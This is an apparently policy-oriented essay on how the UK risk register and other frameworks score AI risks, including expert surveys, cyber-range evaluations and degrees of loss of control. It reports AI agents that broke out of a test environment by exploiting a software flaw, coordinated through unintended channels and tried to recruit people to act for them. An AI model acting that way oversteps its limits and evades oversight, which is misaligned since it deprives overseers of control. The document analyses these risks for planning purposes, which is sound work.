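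Like the other chronic risks, AI has no likelihood or impact score. Instead, officials drew a diagram linking it to five other chronic risks, including fraud and disinformation, and to two acute risks, cyberattack and an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They do not mention loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Their closest statement is a warning that rapid advances may outpace safety measures.

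The plan to renew the *Chronic Risks Analysis* once before the end of this Parliament suits climate change better than it suits AI. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament about tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models. The tests showed that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well above that trend. Doubling every five months, that length would have grown about fivefold in the year between the analysis and the 2026 register.

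### The question about loss of control

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that officials keep every risk under review so that the scenarios are the most appropriate for emergency planning, and that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He did not say whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, but added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has its own AI risk register, which includes them and covers national security, defence, the economy and society.

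The government has therefore written such scenarios, but it does not appear to have published them. Outsiders can't tell how much harm they involve, or whether anyone has scored them on the same scales as a pandemic or a national power failure. A week later, Narayan answered a related question for DSIT in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), describing preparations for emerging risks that included the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative effects on society and national security. That possibility does not fit well in a category for slow, lasting problems.

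The July 2026 edition kept AI among the chronic risks and added seven entries, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) presents these additions in the context of a rapid increase in the sophistication and spread of AI. The UK Government's guide explains that AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people launch them.

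In the water scenario, an attacker installs destructive software on a company's control systems, and the company needs several months to recover. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives a 5–25% likelihood and a "moderate" impact, with up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Officials can account for AI in such a score, but a single band cannot show how much of the likelihood comes from AI. If AI raised the chance of the attack from 6% to 20%, the entry would stay in the same likelihood band.

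### The argument for an acute entry

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are systems that work through long tasks with little human supervision, caused several events that began to look like acute risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported agents that went beyond what their operators intended. Narayan told Parliament that one agent had exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant to create. Some agents tried to get real people to act for them.

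In October 2026, officials warned in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed for. They expected to need new expertise and capabilities. This expectation is very close to the government's test for a separate register entry, which is whether a version of a risk needs significantly different planning.

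The government is already paying for some of those capabilities. Narayan said it had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. Officials must decide how large that capability should be without a public scenario to base it on. Planners had the same difficulty with contact tracers before 2020, because no pandemic scenario called for them.

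The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has also argued for preparing for sudden AI incidents. According to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the centre wants regular tests of the country's readiness that include leading AI companies. It also wants the government to have emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to a model during a crisis. An acute entry in the register would not grant these powers, but it would give the tests a common scenario.

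The government has explained its approach only in outline. Its general reason for not scoring chronic risks is that they are systemic and lasting. That fits much of the entry on AI, since biased decisions, job losses and market power don't begin at a particular moment. Sudden harms from AI would mostly take the form of cyberattacks or biological attacks, which the register already covers. A hospital whose computers fail needs much the same help whether a criminal or an AI agent caused the failure, so a separate entry for AI might count the same harm twice.

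Narayan also said that all of the summer's incidents happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. He thought existing security controls and full monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. This is more reassuring about those incidents than about future ones, because he told Parliament that the affected organisations had met their countries' cyber security standards.

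The government's position is reasonable when applied to consequences but weaker when applied to the response. Police can arrest a criminal gang, and diplomats can put pressure on a hostile state. If a developer loses control of an agent, there may be nobody to arrest or deter, and copies of the agent may be running in several countries. Officials would need to know who can shut the agent down and how quickly, and an ordinary cyberattack scenario doesn't require them to work this out.

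Scoring the entry would be awkward too, because officials would have to choose between their methods for attacks and for accidents, and the choice would affect the score. An escaped AI agent has capabilities but no intent that intelligence agencies know how to assess, and there are few past cases to count. But officials had a similar lack of past cases for "disease X" and scored it anyway.

Some of the missing evidence may come from the government's October plans. Officials said they would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, which are the closest substitute for frequency data on an event that has not yet happened at full scale. They also said they would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from loss of control. The government has therefore begun to treat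 loss of control as a risk that might need an emergency response, though AI as a whole remains on the chronic list.

### Which harms companies and lawmakers count

*Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that the UK has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The committee argued that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. For now, AI assessors mostly use definitions from companies, the European Union and California.

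The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the most explicit of the company documents about how to choose a domain. A domain must meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it closely: (1) there is a plausible route by which AI could cause severe harm; (2) OpenAI can measure the relevant capability; (3) the harm is severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage; (4) people could not already cause the harm without frontier AI; and (5) the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Using these criteria, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

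The last criterion works much like the UK's division between acute and chronic risks, and it excludes most of what UK officials wrote about AI in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The measurement criterion is more worrying. It is sensible for a company that has to run tests, but a dangerous domain could fail it because nobody has yet designed a good test. OpenAI kept a second list of research categories, including autonomous replication, for areas that did not yet meet all the criteria.

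The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures to prevent it. The scenario is unmitigated, like the UK's pandemic scenario. The framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, and models that might undermine human control, but it does not give a number of deaths or dollars.

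The two public frameworks, the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and California's SB 53, both include loss of control. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) count both among several recent legal frameworks that address loss of control, along with a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

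| Framework | Level of harm | Domains | How likelihood enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | There must be a plausible route to the harm |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe", with no number | CBRN, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research, undermining human control | Some levels refer to additional expected harm, without a probability |
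| EU code, July 2025 | Significant effects on health, safety, rights or society, with no number | CBRN, cyberattack, manipulation, loss of control | Developers estimate probability as well as severity |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes by unsupervised AI, escape from control | The risk must be "foreseeable and material" |

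The level of harm that counts as a catastrophe varies widely. An accident that killed 60 people would pass California's threshold for a catastrophe but would score 3, or "moderate", for deaths in the UK register. OpenAI's threshold is at least 100 times higher than California's in dollars and at least 20 times higher in deaths. Comparing two companies' claims that a model poses no catastrophic risk therefore requires checking how each company defines a catastrophe.

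Three of the four frameworks cover a harm only if it is plausible, foreseeable or expected in some sense, and they don't require anyone to estimate its probability. The EU code goes further and requires developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. But developers may express the result in words or as a score, matrix or probability distribution, so two developers' estimates may not be comparable.

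Once a domain has passed the filter, companies mostly measure what the model can do. OpenAI used a "high" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "critical" level for models that could open new ones. The UK assesses attacks by intent and vulnerability as well as capability. A test can show that a model would help someone make a weapon, but not how many people would try or whether anyone would stop them.

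The four frameworks list domains that each need attention, but none ranks them or gives a rule for dividing staff or money between them. The lists also differ. Google DeepMind and the EU code include harmful manipulation, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked domains in April 2025 and left it to other policies.

### What 272 experts estimated

The most direct attempt to rank AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026). It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks over the five years from late 2025, using the Delphi method, which Swiss officials also use for their national risk analysis. The experts gave anonymous estimates online in September 2025. In October and November they saw how the other answers were distributed, read the reasons people had given, and could revise their own estimates. Of the 272 experts,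 214 completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks came from a taxonomy that sorts 1,725 documented risks into groups such as discrimination and weapons. The severity scale had five levels, 1 (negligible), 2 (minor), 3 (substantial), 4 (severe) and 5 (catastrophic), with definitions for ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

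Each expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels instead of choosing one scenario. Someone might give a risk 10% for minor harm, 40% for substantial, 35% for severe and 15% for catastrophic. This supplies several terms of the expected-harm sum, while a reasonable worst case supplies one. The experts did this twice for each risk, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

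The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals for the average expert's estimate.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
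| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | not above 10% |

Competitive dynamics means developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems. Dangerous capabilities covers mass harm from what a system can do, whether through misuse, accident or a system with goals of its own. It overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks, and the study's organisers acknowledge that a model that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both domains.

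All five intervals include every value from 16.9% to 18.1%, and the average severities differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the risks are equal, but the order within the top five carries very little information. On the UK matrix, all five would be in the same box as the pandemic, with the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

Averaging the severity levels also has the same flaw as averaging the register's impact scores. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, such as 50 casualties, and scores 3. Another has a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 75% chance of minor harm, so its average is

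0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.75.

The first risk ranks higher, although the second has a one-in-four chance of killing over a million people. The results may show a mild version of this, because competitive dynamics has the same average severity as weapons and cyberattacks but a lower chance of catastrophe. The probabilities are more useful than average severity for comparing catastrophic risks.

### Eighteen risks above ten per cent

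Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe from AI as a whole, and that the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the catastrophes were all the same event under different names, it could be as low as the highest single estimate.

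The definition of a catastrophe also makes it easier for risks that mostly cost money to reach the top level. It treats a million deaths and $100 billion in damage as equivalent, which values each death at $100,000. At the value the Swiss government uses, $100 billion is equivalent to roughly 10,000 deaths, so the financial threshold is about a hundred times lower than the threshold for deaths. The study's organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. They acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

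This makes it hard to calculate expected deaths from the figures. Multiplying a 21% chance by a million deaths gives 210,000, but some of that 21% is for financial or political catastrophes in which few people die. Asking for a separate probability for each kind of harm would solve the problem but make the survey much longer.

Mitigation reduced the average severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: three from the table above, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks still had a chance of at least 5%. Competitive dynamics had one of the highest chances without new measures, at 16.6%, but mitigation reduced it to a fairly modest 7%. Someone assessing AI risks using only the estimates without new measures would miss this drop.

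The difference between the two cases is a rough measure of something like the benefit of preparing for an emergency, which the UK register leaves out. The organisers described the mitigations in one sentence, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The risks that fell most had also started highest. The organisers say their design cannot show whether that explains the larger falls or whether experts believed these risks were easier to reduce. They also did not ask what any mitigation would cost.

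### How far to trust the panel

The experts specialize in AI risk and do not have a record of accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that, in long-range forecasting, domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best generalist forecasters do. Some panelists nominated themselves, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, who may be especially concerned about it. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America.

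Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they are poor evidence that the panel exaggerated. One tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths, while the panel set it at one million. The organisers found that the panel's judgements were within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. This gives the judgements some support, but a tenfold difference could move a risk from 2% to 20%.

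The confidence intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far such experts might be wrong as a group. The organisers found that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. They treat 10% as a reference line and point out that a small change in the definitions could move a risk across it.

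The ranking also depends on what experts are asked. When every expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% picked power centralization and 22.1% picked disinformation and influence campaigns. Competitive dynamics was not in the top five. Overreliance on AI was eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. The experts may be reacting to vivid risks outside their field, or they may care about harms that the severity scale measures badly.

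The panel also rated the public and the users of AI as the most vulnerable groups, and gave most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose models. It rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. Three of the panel's five most severe risks, competitive dynamics, power centralization and false information, are missing from the domains OpenAI tracked in its 2025 framework. Testing a model can show whether it helps with a cyberattack, but not how much power the company might gain from it.

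### Three degrees of losing control

Even with a probability for each level of harm, a reader wouldn't know what kind of event caused it. The panel's category of weapons and cyberattacks covers both a state that builds autonomous weapons and a person who misuses a commercial chatbot. The organisers accepted such broad categories because finer ones would have made the survey too long. Researchers have begun to subdivide loss-of-control events.

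Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reviewed how people define "loss of control" in writing on AI and in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. Some definitions require only that people lose reliable direction or oversight of a system. Others require that there be no clear way to regain control. The summer's incidents arguably meet the first definition, but nothing so far has met the second. Two experts could therefore put the chance of losing control in the next five years at 90% and 0.1% only because they define the term differently.

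Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose three degrees of loss of control, which differ in how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. In a "deviation", a system does something its operators did not intend, but the harm is limited. In "bounded" loss of control, the harm is serious, but people can still contain the system and recover. In "strict" loss of control, the harm is serious and people have no realistic way to regain control.

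The incidents Narayan described seem to be deviations. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries would exclude deviations and begin somewhere in the bounded category. The definition the Cabinet Office used in October, autonomous systems that evade human oversight, covers all three categories.

An invented example shows how much the degrees could matter to a ranking. Suppose that over five years there is a 2% chance of a bounded event that kills 10,000 people, and a 1 in 25,000 chance of a strict one that kills 100 million. The expected deaths are

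0.02 × 10,000 = 200

0.00004 × 100,000,000 = 4,000.

The strict event accounts for most of the expected harm, but the UK's old threshold of 1 in 20,000 over five years would have excluded it. Officials would have used the bounded event as the reasonable worst case and ranked the whole domain by it. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the strict event may be far more or less likely than assumed here, so the example shows only that one scenario could badly misrepresent the domain.

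Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control differ in kind as well as size, whereas a major Swiss earthquake mostly requires more of the same rescue work as a significant one. After a deviation, a developer can investigate and fix the fault. A bounded event needs an emergency response. Once a strict event begins, people can do almost nothing and must rely on what they did beforehand. The scale's weakness is that officials may be unable to tell a bounded event from a strict one while it is happening, because the difference depends on whether they eventually regain control.

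The three degrees also come without probabilities or death tolls, so they are categories for scenarios and can't yet be scored. DSIT may have gone further in its own AI risk register. But when Jarvis told Parliament that the register includes loss-of-control scenarios, he did not indicate how severe they are or whether people regain control in any of them.

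## What carries over to ranking AI risk domains

AI assessors who copied the register's method could get the ranking wrong in more than one way. The following example uses invented numbers. Each of two AI risk domains can produce at most one of three outcomes over five years, and only deaths count as harm.

| Domain | Smallest outcome | Middle outcome | Largest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 deaths, 20% | 10,000 deaths, 2% | 100,000 deaths, 0.1% |
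| B | 100 deaths, 5% | 50,000 deaths, 0.5% | 5 million deaths, 0.02% |

The expected harms are

A: 200 + 200 + 100 = 500 deaths

B: 5 + 250 + 1,000 = 1,255 deaths,

so B is about two and a half times as dangerous. Now suppose the assessors set aside every outcome with a chance below 0.1%. They lose B's largest outcome and keep A's, which is exactly on the line. The worst cases are then 100,000 deaths for A and 50,000 for B, and a ranking by worst case puts A first.

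If the assessors then multiply each worst case by the chance of any event in the domain, they repeat the mismatch in Matt Hancock's 2018 pandemic briefing:

A: 22.1% × 100,000 = 22,100

B: 5.52% × 50,000 = 2,760.

A now looks eight times as dangerous as B. Multiplying each worst case by its own probability gives 100 for A and 250 for B. That order is right, but only by luck. If B's middle outcome killed 15,000 people, the figures would be 100 and 75, and A would rank first even though B's expected harm would still be 1,080.

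Ranking by expected harm also has a serious weakness, because B's lead depends on the 0.02% chance of its largest outcome. If that chance were below about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, A would be the more dangerous domain. Estimates for events that have never happened are not precise enough to tell those two figures apart. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows assessors which number the ranking depends on, whereas the cut-off removed that number before anyone could argue about it.

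### An Australian test of the UK method

In 2025 an Australian charity, Good Ancestors, came close to applying the UK's procedure to AI. It asked 64 experts about five threats: unreliable AI agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of open-weight models (which anyone can download and alter), easier access to dangerous capabilities, and loss of control. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes this as applying the methodology of the UK's National Risk Assessment.

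The experts first estimated the chance that each threat would cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years. Moderate harm begins at about nine deaths or A$20 million. They then judged how severe the harm could be if it happened. They gave loss of control a 10–20% chance, with a median severity of "catastrophic", meaning more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. Their top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, which they gave a 40–50% chance and a severity of 201 to 1,000 deaths or the equivalent cost.

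The Strategist compares these results with the UK register and concludes that loss of control is similar to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. But the two likelihoods are for events of very different severity. The UK's pandemic band is officially the chance of an outbreak that would kill 840,000 people if nobody acted, whereas the Australian figure is the chance of an event that might kill nine. The claim that all five AI threats exceed traditional dangers such as attacks on public transport has the same problem.

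The survey is less vulnerable than the comparison. Multiplying the experts' two answers is legitimate if they understood severity as what would typically follow once the harm had passed the moderate level. But the survey's wording, in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), is "potential severity", which some experts will have taken to mean the worst that could happen. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking for a probability at every level of harm.

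### Common scales

The case for common severity scales is strong. Without them, calling both a cyberattack and a manipulation campaign "severe" doesn't show that they are comparably harmful. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for severity levels to be standardised as far as possible across harms as different as deaths, property damage and economic disruption. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research has already borrowed from one national register, using the economic threshold of the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment to separate its mildest degree of loss of control from the next.

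The main objection to a common scale is that it contains exchange rates between harms, which people will copy without noticing. Good Ancestors kept the UK's bands for deaths and set the bands for money in Australian dollars. Its "moderate" band begins at nine deaths or A$20 million, about A$2.2 million per death. Its "catastrophic" band begins just above 1,000 deaths or at A$20 billion, about A$20 million per death. The Australian scale therefore kept the UK scale's drift in money per death. Saeri and colleagues raise a harder case in a footnote, suggesting that permanent authoritarian rule, which their scale places beside one million deaths, might belong beside 100 million.

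Assessors who refuse to use a scale still make these judgements whenever they move staff from one domain to another. It is better to write the exchange rates down, as the Swiss do. But assessors shouldn't copy the UK's top band, which would give the same score to four of the six outcomes in the example, from 10,000 deaths to 5 million. An AI scale needs more levels, perhaps one for each tenfold increase.

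### Written scenarios

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, included scenario analysis among the techniques that AI companies could adopt from other safety-critical industries. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote out pathways for six risks, including cyberattack and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Each pathway has a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Assessors can use these pathways to look for steps that could be blocked.

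A more ambitious approach is to quantify every step of a scenario. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a framework in which analysts pick representative scenarios, break each into a sequence of events, and estimate how the sequence would go without AI. They then use benchmarks, standard tests of a model's abilities, to estimate how much AI changes each step, and combine the results. The framework's developers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. The review still calls risk modelling for frontier AI "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries.

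In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about this kind of modelling, one critic guessed that it would be better to describe the AI model to experts and ask them directly for the probability of the outcome. The modellers conceded that some experts had found the benchmark task they were given hardly relevant to the attack step they had to estimate. They planned to add better indicators, such as simulated networks for testing cyberattacks. They also accepted that loss of control is very different from nuclear safety, which the critic had used as a comparison, but were less sure that cyberattacks are.

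Estimating an attack's probability step by step can compound modest errors when they run in the same direction. If an attack has four steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If the estimate for every step is ten percentage points too low, the true figure is 13%, and if every estimate is ten points too high, it is 3%. It seems sensible to also ask for the overall probability directly, and to use the steps to find out why the answers differ.

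Written steps also help planners, whatever the probabilities. An account of which systems an agent has reached and who can switch it off lets a planner work out what a response needs, which the words "loss of control" alone do not. Written steps suit some domains better than others. Chin classes biological and similar weapons as a linear risk, for which traditional techniques work, and recommends other methods where small failures interact and feed back on one another. A race between developers is probably closer to the second kind.

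### Owners and challengers

In the UK, each risk has a lead department. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that AI developers similarly keep a continuously updated register in which a named individual owns every risk. The register would also record each risk's level before and after mitigation, the measurements that signal a change, and a plan with deadlines and resources.

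Naming a risk's owner in a register doesn't guarantee that the owner will prepare for it. The UK health department owned the risk of new diseases for years while its SARS plan was missing. An owner inside an AI company also works for people who want to release the model, a conflict of interest that the health department did not have with influenza. Some domains have no obvious owner. The Strategist points out that Australia has regulators for AI in medical devices and in aviation but nobody responsible for general-purpose AI. I doubt any single company could own the risk of a race between companies. Naming owners is still useful, if only because assessors then discover which domains have none.

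Outside challenge is the usual remedy for a biased owner. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives an example of what outsiders can find. One developer scores each hazard from 1 to 64 using the formula

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

The evaluators gave the developer 0% on how precisely it defined its methodology, because it was unclear how the developer arrived at the score for each component. Another problem is that the formula's severity term consists of duration and speed and leaves out the number of people harmed.

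The UK had expert panels too, but they didn't get a coronavirus pandemic into the assessment. Reviewers mostly comment on the scenarios in front of them. AI assessors could give outside reviewers the right to add a scenario, which the owner would then have to score. The reviewers would also need access, and governments can be as reluctant as companies to disclose information. When a member of Parliament asked in February 2026 how adequate current risk modelling for frontier AI was, Narayan described AISI's purpose but didn't assess the modelling.

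### How long a likelihood lasts

The analogy with national risks is weakest on pace of change, because AI changes even faster than the human threats that the UK scores over two years instead of five. Hydrologists have long records of river levels, and even influenza planners had three or four pandemics to count. Most AI domains have no comparable record, and any records that do exist are of weaker systems than the ones people now use.

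In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Two models then did substantially better than the faster trend. Over two years, capabilities would grow eightfold at the slower rate and 34-fold at the faster one. Over five years, they would grow about 180-fold and 7,000-fold. Neither five-year figure is credible, but estimating the likelihood of AI-assisted cyberattacks over five years requires some assumption about the growth rate.

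AISI also tests whether models can break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the network was weakly defended, nobody was watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

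By December, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which has stronger security controls and no attack route planted by its designers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

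These results don't translate directly into the likelihood of a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A cyber range measures an attacker's capability, but not intent or vulnerability. Vulnerability might fall, since defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses. But at $50 an attempt, many more people can afford to try. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

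The results show how soon a score can go out of date. An assessor who wrote a cyber scenario in April, reasonably assuming that AI could reliably attack only weak networks, would have had to rewrite it within eight months, a third of the way through the UK's shorter assessment period.

A shorter horizon only partly solves the problem, because a likelihood for the next six months won't help anyone decide whether to fund a laboratory or train a response team that will be ready in three years. Different horizons also make domains hard to compare, as the register's two periods already do. Assessors could use one period for every domain, long enough to plan with, and revise the scores after a trigger instead of on a set date. An obvious trigger would be a model solving a test that no earlier model had solved.

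### What one trial does to a likelihood

Evidence can also lower a likelihood estimate. Many people have worried that AI will help amateurs to make biological weapons, mostly because models do well on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

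The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

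To see how that might change a score, suppose an assessor thinks amateurs without AI have a 0.5% chance (again, an invented figure) of causing a deadly outbreak within five years, and that this chance rises in proportion to their success in the laboratory.

| Assumed effect of AI | Resulting chance | UK likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' prediction (27% ÷ 12% = 2.25) | 1.1% | 3 |
| Trial estimate (1.42) | 0.7% | 2 |
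| Trial interval (0.74 to 2.62) | 0.4–1.3% | 2 or 3 |

The central estimate falls by one band, but the interval still includes the old one. The trial can't support a much larger change. So few people finished the core tasks that, by the researchers' calculation, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there is no difference.

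The trial also suggests that multiplying step by step can overstate the effect on a whole sequence. Cubing 1.42, as if the three core tasks were independent, gives a factor of 2.9, but the researchers' estimate for completing all three was 1.32. This is presumably partly because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the next. Assessors who multiply step by step should check the product against a measurement of the whole sequence wherever one exists.

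Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants were beginners who didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the models date from mid-2025. Nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication, about the same as the gap between AISI's two cyber results. The trial also provides little evidence about skilled groups, who may account for most of the expected deaths if the domain resembles B in the example. It would be a mistake to move the biological domain down the list based only on results from amateurs.

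### One scenario per domain

The single reasonable worst case is the part of the UK method that AI assessors have least reason to copy. In the worked example, one scenario accounts for only a fifth of each domain's expected harm, even when assessors assign it the right probability.

The best argument against writing more scenarios is the work involved. Cybersecurity alone has taken nine risk models, and an assessor with a small team can't do that for every domain. But domains don't all need the same number of scenarios. In B, the middle and largest outcomes make up more than 99% of the expected harm, so two scenarios would be enough. In A, each of the three outcomes contributes between 20% and 40%, so dropping any of them would leave out at least 20% of the expected harm. Assessors need a rough estimate of the expected harm from each outcome before they can tell which case they are in. This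 is circular, but still workable because the first estimate can be very rough.

People ranking AI risk domains should also add a scenario wherever the response would be different, however little it adds to the domain's total. Each degree of loss of control, for example, would need a different response and so its own scenario.

### Safeguards on or off

AISI's December range and the biology trial both used models without their usual safeguards, and both teams said so. Disclosing this is good practice, because whether a model has its safeguards can affect test results more than anything else about it. Researchers cited by Good Ancestors found that open-weight models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests as released, and with about 95% after the researchers removed the safeguards.

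Always assuming that safeguards fail can rank AI risk domains in the wrong order. There is a reasonable case for the assumption, because nobody knows how well safeguards will hold and a developer's estimate is likely to be flattering. It is correct for open-weight models, since anyone determined enough can remove the safeguards. But for a model that people can use only through the developer's servers, it ignores most of what the developer does to prevent harm. Suppose safeguards prevent 80% of the harm in domain B and 20% in domain A. Without them, B leads by 1,255 to 500, and with them A leads by 400 to 251.

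The practical solution is to record figures both with and without safeguards, as the Delphi study and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* do in different ways. The worst option is a list that assesses some domains with safeguards and others without, as in UKHSA's two pandemic scenarios, because its order then has no clear meaning.

### Where to stop

Any assessment has to exclude some outcomes, because without a cut-off a person can put any domain at the top by imagining a sufficiently terrible one. One chance in a million of killing a billion people adds 1,000 expected deaths, as much as B's largest outcome, and a person can assert that chance without any evidence. This seems to me the hardest objection to ranking by expected harm.

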